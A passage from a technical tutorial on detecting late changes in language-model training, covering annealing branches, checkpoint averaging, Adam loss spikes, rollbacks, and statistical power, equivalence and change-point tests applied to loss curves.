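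A language model's loss is still far from zero at the end of training, so some of its noise probably persists and annealing should help, but the benefit may not be linear in $\eta$. If the 0.06-nat cost in the invented run were proportional to $\eta^2$, linear annealing would remove 0.0114 nats in the first interval and only 0.0006 in the last. A researcher who expected 0.006 in every interval would find an unexplained drop of 0.0054 nats in the first, eleven times the signal she is looking for.

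She can check the rule by running short branches at half and a quarter of the peak learning rate, and estimating the extra loss from bouncing in each once the loss has settled. In the invented case, a linear rule would give 0.03 nats at half the peak rate and 0.015 at a quarter, while a quadratic rule would give 0.015 and about 0.004.

Singh and colleagues say their models can't explain why annealing over roughly 20% to 35% of a run works well in practice. In every case they studied, the best choice was no annealing, nearly full annealing, or anything in a broad range close to full. They suspect learning new features might be part of the explanation, so their results don't rule out a refinement during annealing.

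### Forking the run

The most direct way to isolate the effect of the learning rate is to continue one stable-phase checkpoint in two ways.

1. *Choose the fork.* The researcher takes a checkpoint from before the suspected refinement and restores its weights and optimiser state. Dremov and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser made the result slightly worse for their square-root curve. She should also avoid forking just after a loss spike. In one run by Wen and colleagues, this raised the final loss by about 0.02 nats, forty times the invented signal.

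2. *Train two branches.* One keeps the constant learning rate and the other anneals. Both see the same batches in the same order, and she saves checkpoints at the same steps.

3. *Choose comparison tokens.* For each token in the group, she finds others that were about as uncertain at the fork. She should match them on the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Matching on the measured loss would favour tokens that happened to have an unusually high or low loss at that checkpoint.

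4. *Subtract the general drop.* She measures both sets on held-out text, because models tend to do better on batches they have trained on recently and annealing changes this pattern. The group's extra change from annealing is

$$E = \big(L^{\text{anneal}}_{\text{group}}-L^{\text{const}}_{\text{group}}\big)-\big(L^{\text{anneal}}_{\text{match}}-L^{\text{const}}_{\text{match}}\big).$$

If annealing lowers the loss by 0.56 nats on the group and by 0.06 on the matched tokens, $E$ is −0.5.

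The same refinement could happen in both branches and leave $E$ at zero, so she also has to compare each branch with the fork, again after subtracting the change on matched tokens. A refinement may come later in the annealed branch than in the other, because in the river-valley model, linear annealing to zero moves the model only half as far downstream as the same number of steps at the peak rate.

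She should repeat the experiment with several data orders, using the same order for both branches in each pair. As with different seeds, the timing of the extra drop may vary, so she should look for it within a window of steps.

In a run as long as Pythia's, a 10,000-step branch takes about 7% as much compute as the original training. Three pairs of branches would take 42%, or slightly less if the original run already provides one of the constant-rate branches.

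### Averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate branch

The forked branches show what annealing changed, but not whether the improvement was already present and hidden by bouncing. To find out, the researcher can average the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-rate branch. If the checkpoints lie on different sides of the valley, their average lies closer to the river, without any training at a low learning rate.

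Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how this imitates annealing. Let $\theta_0$ be the checkpoint at the fork, $g_i$ the change subtracted from the weights during interval $i$, and $c_j$ the share of checkpoint $j$ in the average. Each later checkpoint contains all the changes before it, so

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j = \theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j.$$

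An equal average of eleven checkpoints, one at the fork and one at the end of each of ten intervals, includes 10/11 of the first interval's change, 9/11 of the second's, and so on down to 1/11 of the last's. This resembles a linearly falling learning rate, but it differs from annealing because every change came from training at the peak rate. A low learning rate would have led to different weights and therefore different gradients. Averaging is useful as a control because of this difference.

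Tian and colleagues compared annealing with checkpoint averaging on a 16.3-billion-parameter model that activates 1.4 billion parameters per token. They forked the model after 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and trained each branch for another 400 billion. The best annealed checkpoint had a mean benchmark score of 62.67, compared with 63.95 for the best average of constant-rate checkpoints. In this model, at least, averaging provided most of the benchmark gain usually credited to annealing.

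Other recent language-model work gives similar evidence. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent stable-phase checkpoints to judge a model's quality without a separate annealing run. Averaging helped less once annealing began, as we would expect if both remove the same noise. In *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), models with 150 million and 300 million parameters had substantially lower losses in long runs with a constant learning rate and averaging than with cosine decay. But the comparison includes many intermediate points, where a cosine schedule may not have finished annealing.

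Averaging eleven checkpoints still leaves one eleventh of the extra loss from bouncing, if the loss surface is bowl-shaped and the checkpoints' deviations are independent. In the invented run this is about 0.0055 nats, so the refinement would still be hard to detect in the loss of the averaged weights. Averaging also mixes weights from before and after any change within the window. To test for progress, the researcher should average one set of checkpoints from before the suspected refinement and another from after it, then compare the two averages.

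The average can also settle away from the minimum. Hu and colleagues prove this for the lopsided loss $x^2/2+a(\sin x-x)$ with $0<a<1$, which has its minimum at zero. A weight that keeps bouncing at a constant learning rate spends more time on the gentler, positive side, so its average position is above zero however many steps the average includes.

They found a related gap in a 675-million-parameter image generator, which they scored with FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). At step 400,000, the score was 9.21 with a constant rate and averaging, 9.49 with annealing alone, and 9.12 with both annealing and averaging. Combining them beat averaging alone from four of five starting points, so annealing and averaging weren't interchangeable. This is a different kind of model and FID isn't a loss, but the result shows that a remaining gap between the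 annealed and averaged models doesn't prove that a mechanism changed.

Averaging can serve as a control only if it happens after training. The method in *ScheduleFree+* (2026) feeds the running average back into training, which changes the path the weights take.

### What each outcome would mean

The table lists the main combinations. "Drop" means the group's loss has fallen clearly more since the fork than the loss on matched tokens, for most data orders. The averaged model combines constant-rate checkpoints from after the suspected refinement, and its drop is measured from an average of checkpoints from before the fork.

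| Constant rate | Constant rate, averaged | Annealed | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Drop | Drop | The refinement happened and didn't need annealing |
| No drop | Drop | Drop | The refinement happened at the constant rate, but bouncing hid it |
| No drop | No drop | Drop | Annealing caused a change specific to the group, or averaging failed to recover an existing one |
| Drop | Drop | No drop | The annealed branch may not have progressed far enough |
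| No drop | No drop | No drop | The loss shows no refinement of detectable size |

If the averages from before and after the fork do equally well on the group, and both do better than single checkpoints, the ability was probably there before the fork. A drop only in the annealed branch is the hardest result to interpret. The researcher can try shorter averaging windows, but she will probably have to examine the mechanism itself, as a later section does with a code model that has an annealing branch. If only the constant-rate branch shows a drop, she can repeat the experiment with a longer stable phase before annealing.

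### When the training data changes too

Many developers switch to a smaller, higher-quality dataset when they start annealing, so the new data or the falling learning rate could lower the loss. For example, more mathematics in the training data could lower the loss on equations without changing how the model handles verb agreement.

Tian and colleagues gave the new data to both branches, so their comparison isolates the learning rate. It can't show what the new data did, because neither branch continued on the old data. To separate the effects, a researcher needs four branches from the same fork:

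| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | A | B |
| Annealed | C | D |

The difference between A and C is the effect of annealing on the old data, and the difference between A and B is the effect of the new data at a constant rate. If the group's loss drops in D by more than these two effects combined, the lower rate and the new data reinforce each other. The reverse is also possible, since new data can make the model worse at what it learned from the old data.

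If she can run only two branches, she should use the same data in both. Comparing A with C would show whether annealing alone can produce the drop. Comparing B with D would show what annealing adds in a run that also switches datasets, which is more relevant if she wants to explain a released model. Comparing A with D would reproduce the original problem, because both the learning rate and the data would differ.

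## Handling loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, after which the loss either recovers or diverges. When a researcher is looking for a late refinement to a mechanism, a spike can ruin an average over checkpoints, or it can mark when the mechanism changed. Developers often respond by rewinding the run, which alters the training that follows.

### How Adam can cause a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace spikes to the way Adam sets the size of its steps. For each weight $\theta$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the rule is

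$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives larger steps to weights whose gradients have recently been small. The setting $\beta_2$ determines how slowly $v_t$ reacts. If the gradients vanished, $\sqrt{v_t}$ would take about 1,400 steps to halve at the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, and about 27 steps at 0.95.

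On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $\lambda$, plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands higher up the opposite side. Adam has a similar limit, but its effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ and the averaging of gradients makes it more tolerant:

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v_t}} < 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

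For the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the right-hand side is 38. Bai and colleagues ran Adam on the loss $\theta^2/2$, which has a curvature of 1, and the spike began when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

A spike then develops in five stages.

1. The loss falls steadily and the gradients shrink.
2. The average $v_t$ shrinks after them, so the effective learning rate grows.
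3. The effective learning rate crosses the limit. The weights overshoot and the gradients start to grow, but $v_t$ still consists mostly of old, larger values that are fading, so it continues to fall. This makes the overshooting worse, and the loss shoots up.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise $v_t$, which shortens the steps.
5. The effective learning rate drops below the limit and the loss recovers.

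One run with $\beta_2=0.99$ crossed the limit at step 782, but $v_t$ didn't rise until step 845. With $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, $v_t$ rose almost immediately, and the loss only oscillated.

A real network's loss can keep falling in most directions while one is unstable. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling. In a two-layer network, the largest curvature in any direction passed the limit at step 179, but the spike came at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also passed the limit. Raising $\varepsilon$ caps the effective learning rate, and raising it to 0.1 at that point prevented the spike.

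The loss of a 10-million-parameter transformer spiked seven times during training, and each spike coincided with the curvature along the gradient staying above the limit for three steps in a row. The researchers added the three-step requirement after finding that single crossings often occurred without a spike in this model, so the perfect match needs confirming on new runs.

The largest test by Bai and colleagues was a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times at $\beta_2=0.999$ and less often at lower values, which is good evidence that a slow $v_t$ contributes to spikes in language models. The evidence on timing is more limited at this scale because they present curvature measurements for only one representative spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. The proof of the five stages covers a single weight on a bowl-shaped loss, and they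 expect the shape of the loss surface to matter as well in large models.

### Numerical precision and bad data

Lowering $\beta_2$ doesn't prevent every spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) still produced spikes with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, although they deliberately used high learning rates. They blame some of these spikes on rounding in the readout, the final layer that scores every possible next token.

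Adam lets the average score drift, and if it drifts far enough, rounding can erase the differences between tokens' scores. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But computers store large numbers more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 2 apart between 256 and 512.

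Chen and colleagues varied the numerical precision of the final layer in 28-million-parameter models. Runs that stored and computed the layer in 16 bits failed first, and runs that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in 16 failed later. With 32 bits for both, all five seeds stayed stable. The researchers call these failures time-bomb spikes because the loss looks healthy for most of training, then rises and doesn't recover.

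Bad data may also cause loss spikes. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained 20 models with different seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps.

For a 540-million-parameter model, none of the 20 runs diverged when 30% of tokens were noise, and all 20 diverged at 70%. No run diverged on clean text at any model size. Many seeds were necessary because runs with identical settings often had different outcomes. Even with 20 seeds, zero divergences is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. A 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs with only 5% noise and in none of 20 with clean text. If noise made no difference, three divergences among these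 40 runs would all fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time.

The definition excludes spikes that recover quickly, so the experiment shows that bad data can make a run diverge but not that it causes ordinary spikes.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to tell bad data from an excessive learning rate. They recorded the largest attention logit, the raw score that determines how much attention one token pays to another, at step 1,000. Settings with too high a learning rate began to diverge when this logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000. These thresholds come from one training recipe, so a researcher would need to recalibrate them for another.

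### Narrow and wide spikes

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and counts spikes in all of them with one rule. If $y_t$ is the training loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ is its median over the preceding 1% of the run, then

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t},$$

where $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the loss and its rolling median in the same window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the jitter is normally distributed. A spike starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

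Half the spikes in the first phase of the largest model's training lasted four steps or fewer. In one narrow spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. In a wide one, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

A one-step spike may come from an unusually difficult batch rather than a change in the weights. Narrow spikes also rarely coincide with a checkpoint. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a four-step spike has a 0.4% chance of including one, compared with 15% for a 151-step spike. Narrow spikes therefore mostly affect analysis of the training log, while wide ones can spoil a checkpoint comparison.

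Loss spikes can happen late in training. In the runs with a constant learning rate, between 43% and 67% of spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, compared with 91% in the smallest model, which used cosine decay. An even spread would put 40% there. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the long constant phase explains the late spikes. This is plausible, but model size could also explain the difference, since the family has only one cosine run.

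In a run as long as Pythia's, the rolling median's window is 1,430 steps, so if the loss stays raised for more than about 715 steps, the raised loss becomes the new median and no longer counts as a spike. The rule that Zhang and colleagues use would catch a rise that long if it exceeded 0.5 nats, but it would miss the 151-step spike, so a researcher should apply both rules.

### Keeping spikes out of an average

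Suppose one of 30 checkpoints in the invented run was saved during a spike, when the loss was 1 nat too high. The mean loss rises by 0.033 nats, about 67 times the refinement's signal of 0.0005 nats. The standard deviation across checkpoints, which estimates the noise, rises to about 0.18 nats from the assumed 0.002.

The researcher can limit the influence of loss spikes by using a statistic that extreme values barely change. She should first subtract the trend, fitting the line with a method that resists outliers, since one spike can tilt an ordinary least-squares line.

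| Summary of 30 checkpoints | Shift caused by the spike | Standard error without a spike, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.033 nats | 1 |
| Median | about 0.0001 nats | about 1.25 |
| Mean without the three highest and three lowest | about 0.0001 nats | about 1.03 |

The trimmed mean costs almost no precision and tolerates up to three spiked checkpoints. The median tolerates more.

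Trimming only the high values would be a mistake. If she dropped the three highest losses from 30 checkpoints after the suspected refinement but kept all the checkpoints before it, noise alone would create an apparent improvement of about 0.0004 nats, which is three quarters of the signal she is looking for.

She can also exclude spiked checkpoints, but she should choose the exclusion rule before looking at the held-out losses and apply it to the whole run. She can use the training log to identify spikes without consulting the measurement she wants to test. For example, the rule might exclude any checkpoint saved between the start of a spike and 500 steps after its end.

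The margin after the spike is necessary because the loss can meet the end condition before it has fully recovered. In the earlier example, the choice of text alone gave the loss on a Pythia batch a standard error of 0.0017 nats. A loss still 0.0017 nats too high would soon stay below $z=2$ for three steps, even though this excess is more than three times the invented signal. To choose the margin, she can measure how long held-out loss takes to settle after spikes elsewhere in the run. She should also report the result without exclusions, so readers can see how much it depends on the exclusion rule.

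An exclusion rule based on loss spikes won't catch every abnormal checkpoint. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and by about 15 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Both scores recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, and the training loss showed no corresponding spike. Such a checkpoint needs the same checks as any other outlier before anyone interprets it.

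### Evidence that spikes leave lasting changes

After a spike, the loss may return to its old level even though the model has changed. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model with two weights and loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$, and these points form a valley whose curvature is $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

At a learning rate of 0.95, the weights can settle only where the curvature is below $2/0.95$, or about 2.11. If they start where the curvature is higher, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01. Researchers call such a spike a catapult. Afterward, the model computes the same product with different weights, so a catapult can produce a loss-neutral change.

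*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that catapults changed larger networks in a useful way, bringing their sensitivity to inputs closer to that of the true function they were learning. Smaller batches caused more catapults and better test performance. But batch size can affect learning in other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the catapults caused the improvement.

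Bai and colleagues compared the losses before and after spikes in small transformers trained on 1,800 sequences. After some spikes, both training and test loss resumed their decline. After others, the test loss improved sharply, stopped improving, or never recovered. All of these spikes began when training crossed the stability limit, so the trigger can't be used to predict what follows. They didn't examine the models' mechanisms.

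Slingshots are a related kind of recoverable spike, seen mainly in grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. According to Chen and colleagues, two other groups have traced slingshots to numerical errors in the gradients. One of them also trained GPT models and found abnormally large output scores but no slingshots, so results from grokking may not carry over to language models.

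Some spikes do lasting damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes from which a chemistry model's training loss did not recover on its own. But none of these studies compares a language model's mechanism before and after a spike late in pretraining from which the loss recovered. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether spikes in large runs are catapults.

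### Comparing checkpoints around a spike

A researcher can test this in her own run. Suppose a spike in the invented run starts at step 84,300 and the loss recovers by step 84,600. She compares the checkpoints at steps 84,000 and 85,000, measuring both the loss on the token group and something inside the model, such as how much disabling a particular attention head hurts performance.

Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, one before a loss spike and one after, will differ even if the spike did nothing, because ordinary training also changes the model. Isolating the spike's effect therefore requires control pairs, which are checkpoints the same distance apart, at the same learning rate and from a similar stage of training, with no spike between them. With 19 control pairs, the spike pair would show the largest change of all 20 by chance 5% of the time, assuming each pair was equally likely to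 do so. Researchers should choose the measurement in advance or correct for the number they try. If the run has several spikes, they can compare the average change across those spikes with the average across the controls.

An unusually large change in the mechanism still wouldn't show that the spike caused it. In Bai and colleagues' account, gradients shrink as the model learns, and this sets up the conditions for the spike. The mechanism might therefore have changed before the spike.

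To separate the two, she can restart from step 84,000 several times. In some branches she lets the spike happen, and in others she tries to suppress it by briefly raising $\varepsilon$. If the mechanism changes only in the branches with a spike, the spike probably contributed. Raising $\varepsilon$ also slows learning, so she should make the same adjustment during a stretch without a spike to see what it does by itself.

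### Rollbacks and skipped batches

Developers usually intervene after a bad spike. The team that trained PaLM, a large Google language model described in 2022, restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. According to Chen and colleagues, the team also found that the same batches did not cause a spike when replayed from a different checkpoint, so the batches alone could not explain the spikes. In their own small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike.

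The largest run in *K2-Horizon* shows how complicated a model's training history can become. Its developers usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, but 40 times they went back further. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. They resumed training ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the loss soon spiked again. The run then restarted more than forty times from step 200,500, until the developers went back to step 200,000.

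A search for late changes that uses only the final model's history will miss most of the spikes that occurred. In the first phase of that run, 184 of the 267 spikes were on branches that the developers later abandoned. The developers also kept trying until training went smoothly, so the noise in the surviving branch may understate how much the loss would vary in a fresh attempt.

The log can contain the same step number several times, once for each attempt. A researcher has to identify the branch that led to the final model and make sure both of her checkpoints belong to it. Otherwise she may mistake the difference between two branches for a change over time.

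Skipping data also breaks comparisons between runs. After one run skips 300 batches, it trains on each remaining batch 300 steps earlier than a run that skipped nothing. The two runs then use different batches at the same step, so subtracting one's loss from the other's no longer cancels the effects of shared data. Matching the losses by batch would fix this, but the models would then have trained for different numbers of steps.

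For each intervention, a developer should record where the spike began, which checkpoint training resumed from, which batches were skipped, and whether the optimiser state or any settings changed. A researcher with this record can avoid comparisons that cross an intervention. If the suspected refinement is right next to an intervention, she can fork the run at a point without a spike, rewind it by the same number of steps and skip the same number of batches. Any resulting change in the token group's loss estimates the intervention's effect in the absence of a spike.

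## Testing whether a missing loss signal is informative

Suppose the researcher compares her checkpoints on the chosen token group, and the difference is not statistically significant given the measured noise floor. At the usual 5% level, this means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than 5% of the time. A real refinement can give the same result if the measurement is too noisy to detect it.

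If induction heads had formed late in a run, the loss would probably have shown a bump, so a flat curve is some evidence against an event of that size. It is almost no evidence against a small transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it says, as a general rule, that a flat slope isn't evidence that no transition occurred. The review applies to loss curves the same caution that Halsey (2025) gives biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* about conventional significance tests, which can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour.

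### How far a null result should move belief

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when it is there. The test misses such an effect with probability $1-\text{power}$. If nothing changed, it correctly stays quiet with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, a null result therefore changes the odds of a refinement as follows:

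$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the researcher's belief in the refinement changes like this:

| Power | Belief after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 88% |
| 50% | 34% | 83% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 32% |

A null result from a test with 20% power is almost no evidence against the refinement. Even with 95% power, someone who had good reason to expect the refinement should give it about a one-in-three chance after a null result.

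In the invented run, with one checkpoint on each side and a million tokens, the standard error of the average loss was 0.0028 nats. The power to detect a drop of 0.0005 nats is then 5.4%, barely above the false-alarm rate, so a null result lowers a 50% prior only to 49.9%. For a refinement that doesn't change the loss, the power equals the false-alarm rate, and a null result doesn't change the odds.

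### The minimum detectable effect

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect is $\delta$, 80% of measurements will be larger than $\delta-0.84\,\text{SE}$. To have 80% power, that value must equal the threshold, so the minimum detectable effect is

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\,\text{SE}\approx 2.8\,\text{SE}.$$

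For 95% power it is about 3.6 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns the formula round to find the sample size for a paired comparison of two models. If the paired differences have a spread of $s_d$, the researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent observations. With a spread of 0.3 nats, detecting the invented run's 0.0005 nats takes about 2.8 million tokens. If losses within each 1,000-token document have a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 31 million.

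Getting enough text is easier than getting enough checkpoints. With checkpoint noise of 0.002 nats, averaging the loss over $k$ independent checkpoints on each side of the change gives an error of $0.002\sqrt{2/k}$ in the difference. Reducing that error to the necessary 0.00018 nats takes about 251 checkpoints on each side, or 502 in all. A 143,000-step run saved every 1,000 steps has fewer than a third of that number. This calculation also ignores the slope of the loss curve, and fitting it would require roughly four times as many checkpoints. So in this run, no analysis of the average loss can make a null result informative about this refinement.

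On the affected tokens alone, the signal is 0.5 nats. With the assumed noise of 0.05 nats per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.07 nats and the minimum detectable effect is 0.2 nats, so one checkpoint on each side of the change is enough. A million tokens of text contain about 1,000 affected tokens, enough to make evaluation noise negligible here.

A test can detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but less reliably. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of feedback for AI code editors, reports a wording effect of 27.6 percentage points, below its minimum detectable effect of 34.9, and concludes that the study could neither show nor rule out an effect of that size. This slightly understates the test's ability to show one, since by the formula above it would detect a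 true effect of 27.6 points about 60% of the time.

The same study shows why correlated observations should not be counted as independent. It had 468 pairs of results for each model, but they came from 13 repetitions of the same 36 tasks. Depending on how strongly repetitions of a task agreed, the pairs provided as much information as between about 38 and 195 independent pairs. Correlated checkpoints likewise provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

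### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers sometimes recalculate power using the observed difference as if it were the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that the p value already determines this observed power, so a low value adds nothing to the finding that the result was not significant. In their standard example, a result exactly at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and any less significant result has less.

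Hoenig and Heisey also show that a non-significant result doesn't necessarily rule out a larger effect, even if the test had high power to detect it. In their example, the measured effect is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, which is narrowly non-significant. The test had 97% power against a true effect of 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so an effect of 4 is still compatible with the data.

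The belief formula above has the same weakness if someone applies it after seeing the measurement. In this example, the measurement of 2 is exactly halfway between 0 and 4, so it should leave an even prior between no effect and an effect of 4 unchanged. The formula would cut the probability of an effect of 4 to about 3%, because it describes the average null result and this one was nearly significant.

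Once the researcher has a measured difference $d$, she should use it. For normally distributed errors and a predicted effect $\delta$, the correct update is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta d-\delta^2/2}{\text{SE}^2}\right).$$

With $d=2$ and $\delta=4$ the exponent is zero and the odds stay the same. A measurement slightly above 2 would raise them, even if it wasn't significant. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where a non-significant result sometimes favours the theory it seems to refute. Power is for planning a comparison or for judging a report that gives only "not significant". The researcher needs the estimate and its interval to interpret a measurement she already has.

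### Equivalence tests

To claim that a change was negligible, a researcher first has to choose the smallest effect of interest, $\Delta$, below which she would consider any change negligible. An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the change is at least as large as $\Delta$ until the data show otherwise.

The standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one for a rise of $\Delta$ or more and one for a fall of $\Delta$ or more. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the change lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie within that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses only one tail.

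Suppose she decides in advance that a change of under 0.25 nats on the token group would not matter. She measures a drop of 0.06 nats with a standard error of 0.07. The 90% interval runs from a drop of 0.18 to a rise of 0.06, which is within the 0.25-nat margin, so the test succeeds. The test can't succeed on the average loss, because a single pair of checkpoints gives an interval about 0.009 nats wide, too wide to fit between −0.0005 and 0.0005.

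Planning an equivalence test takes some care. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the required sample size as

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for 80% power when the true difference is zero. But both tests have to succeed. With this sample size, each one fails 20% of the time, and they fail on different occasions, so the power is only 60%. The correct multiplier replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the required number of observations by about 39%. The paper rightly adds that the requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches $\Delta$.

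*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applied equivalence tests to the loss of language models that send each token through only some of their parts. It compared ten pairs of models that used variants of one routing method. Five pairs were equivalent within 0.02 nats and all ten within 0.03. As a control, the study included a different router whose loss was 0.033 nats lower than the best variant's (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). That router would fail the equivalence test at a margin of 0.03, which suggests that the measurement was sensitive enough. It would pass at 0.05, the study's most generous margin, so that margin is too wide to distinguish the router from the best variant.

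In the same experiments, two runs of one configuration with different seeds differed by 0.013 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. The difference is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but negligible because the whole interval lies within the 0.03 margin.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, also asks them to justify it on practical grounds. In the token-group example, someone who saw the interval first could set a margin of 0.19 nats and pass. Researchers can still report that the data exclude changes of 0.18 nats or more, as long as they don't present that number as a margin chosen beforehand.

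Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a good example of reporting which effect sizes the data rule out. They studied how an AI judge's scores change when a new version replaces the old one, and asked whether giving both versions the same facts would close the gap. Doing so changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158). They report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or larger, and call such figures exclusion bounds. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests based on e-values, an alternative to p values, for researchers who want to choose a margin after seeing the data.

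### Searching many intervals and token groups

So far the researcher has known where to look. If she instead tests 100 token groups in each of the run's 143 checkpoint intervals, she makes 14,300 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 715 would look significant even if nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The detection threshold then rises from 1.96 to 4.64 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises with it:

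| Search | Tests | Minimum detectable effect | On the token group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, one interval | 1 | 2.8 SE | 0.20 nats |
| One group, every interval | 143 | 4.4 SE | 0.31 nats |
| 100 groups, every interval | 14,300 | 5.5 SE | 0.39 nats |

The invented refinement is about 7 standard errors on its own token group, so the full search would still detect it 99% of the time. The effect size needed for detection rises slowly with the number of tests because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Correcting for 666 comparisons between 37 models raised its minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

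But thresholds this high are reliable only if the researcher knows the noise accurately. If the noise was estimated from nine checkpoints, the correct threshold is about 11 standard errors instead of 4.64, and the search would probably miss the refinement. With 30 checkpoints, the threshold is about 5.7. Checkpoint noise may also produce large deviations more often than a normal distribution does. Calculation can't reveal this, so the injection test below checks for it on real data.

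A claim that nothing changed anywhere requires all 14,300 comparisons to pass their own equivalence tests. The 5% level needs no correction, because a single failure is enough to prevent the claim, but requiring every test to pass reduces power. For an 80% chance that they all pass when nothing has changed, the margin has to be about 6 standard errors, or 0.42 nats on a group with this much noise. The full search could therefore rule out a change of 0.5 nats anywhere in the run, but probably not one of 0.25 nats.

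### Change-point tests

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints wastes information if the change lasts, because every later checkpoint also shows it. A change-point test combines them. In the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), the researcher first subtracts the expected trend from the loss. She then computes

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+z_i-k),$$

where $z_i$ is how far the loss at checkpoint $i$ lies below the trend, in standard deviations of checkpoint noise. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, makes small random drops fade away. A lasting drop keeps adding to the sum until it crosses a threshold.

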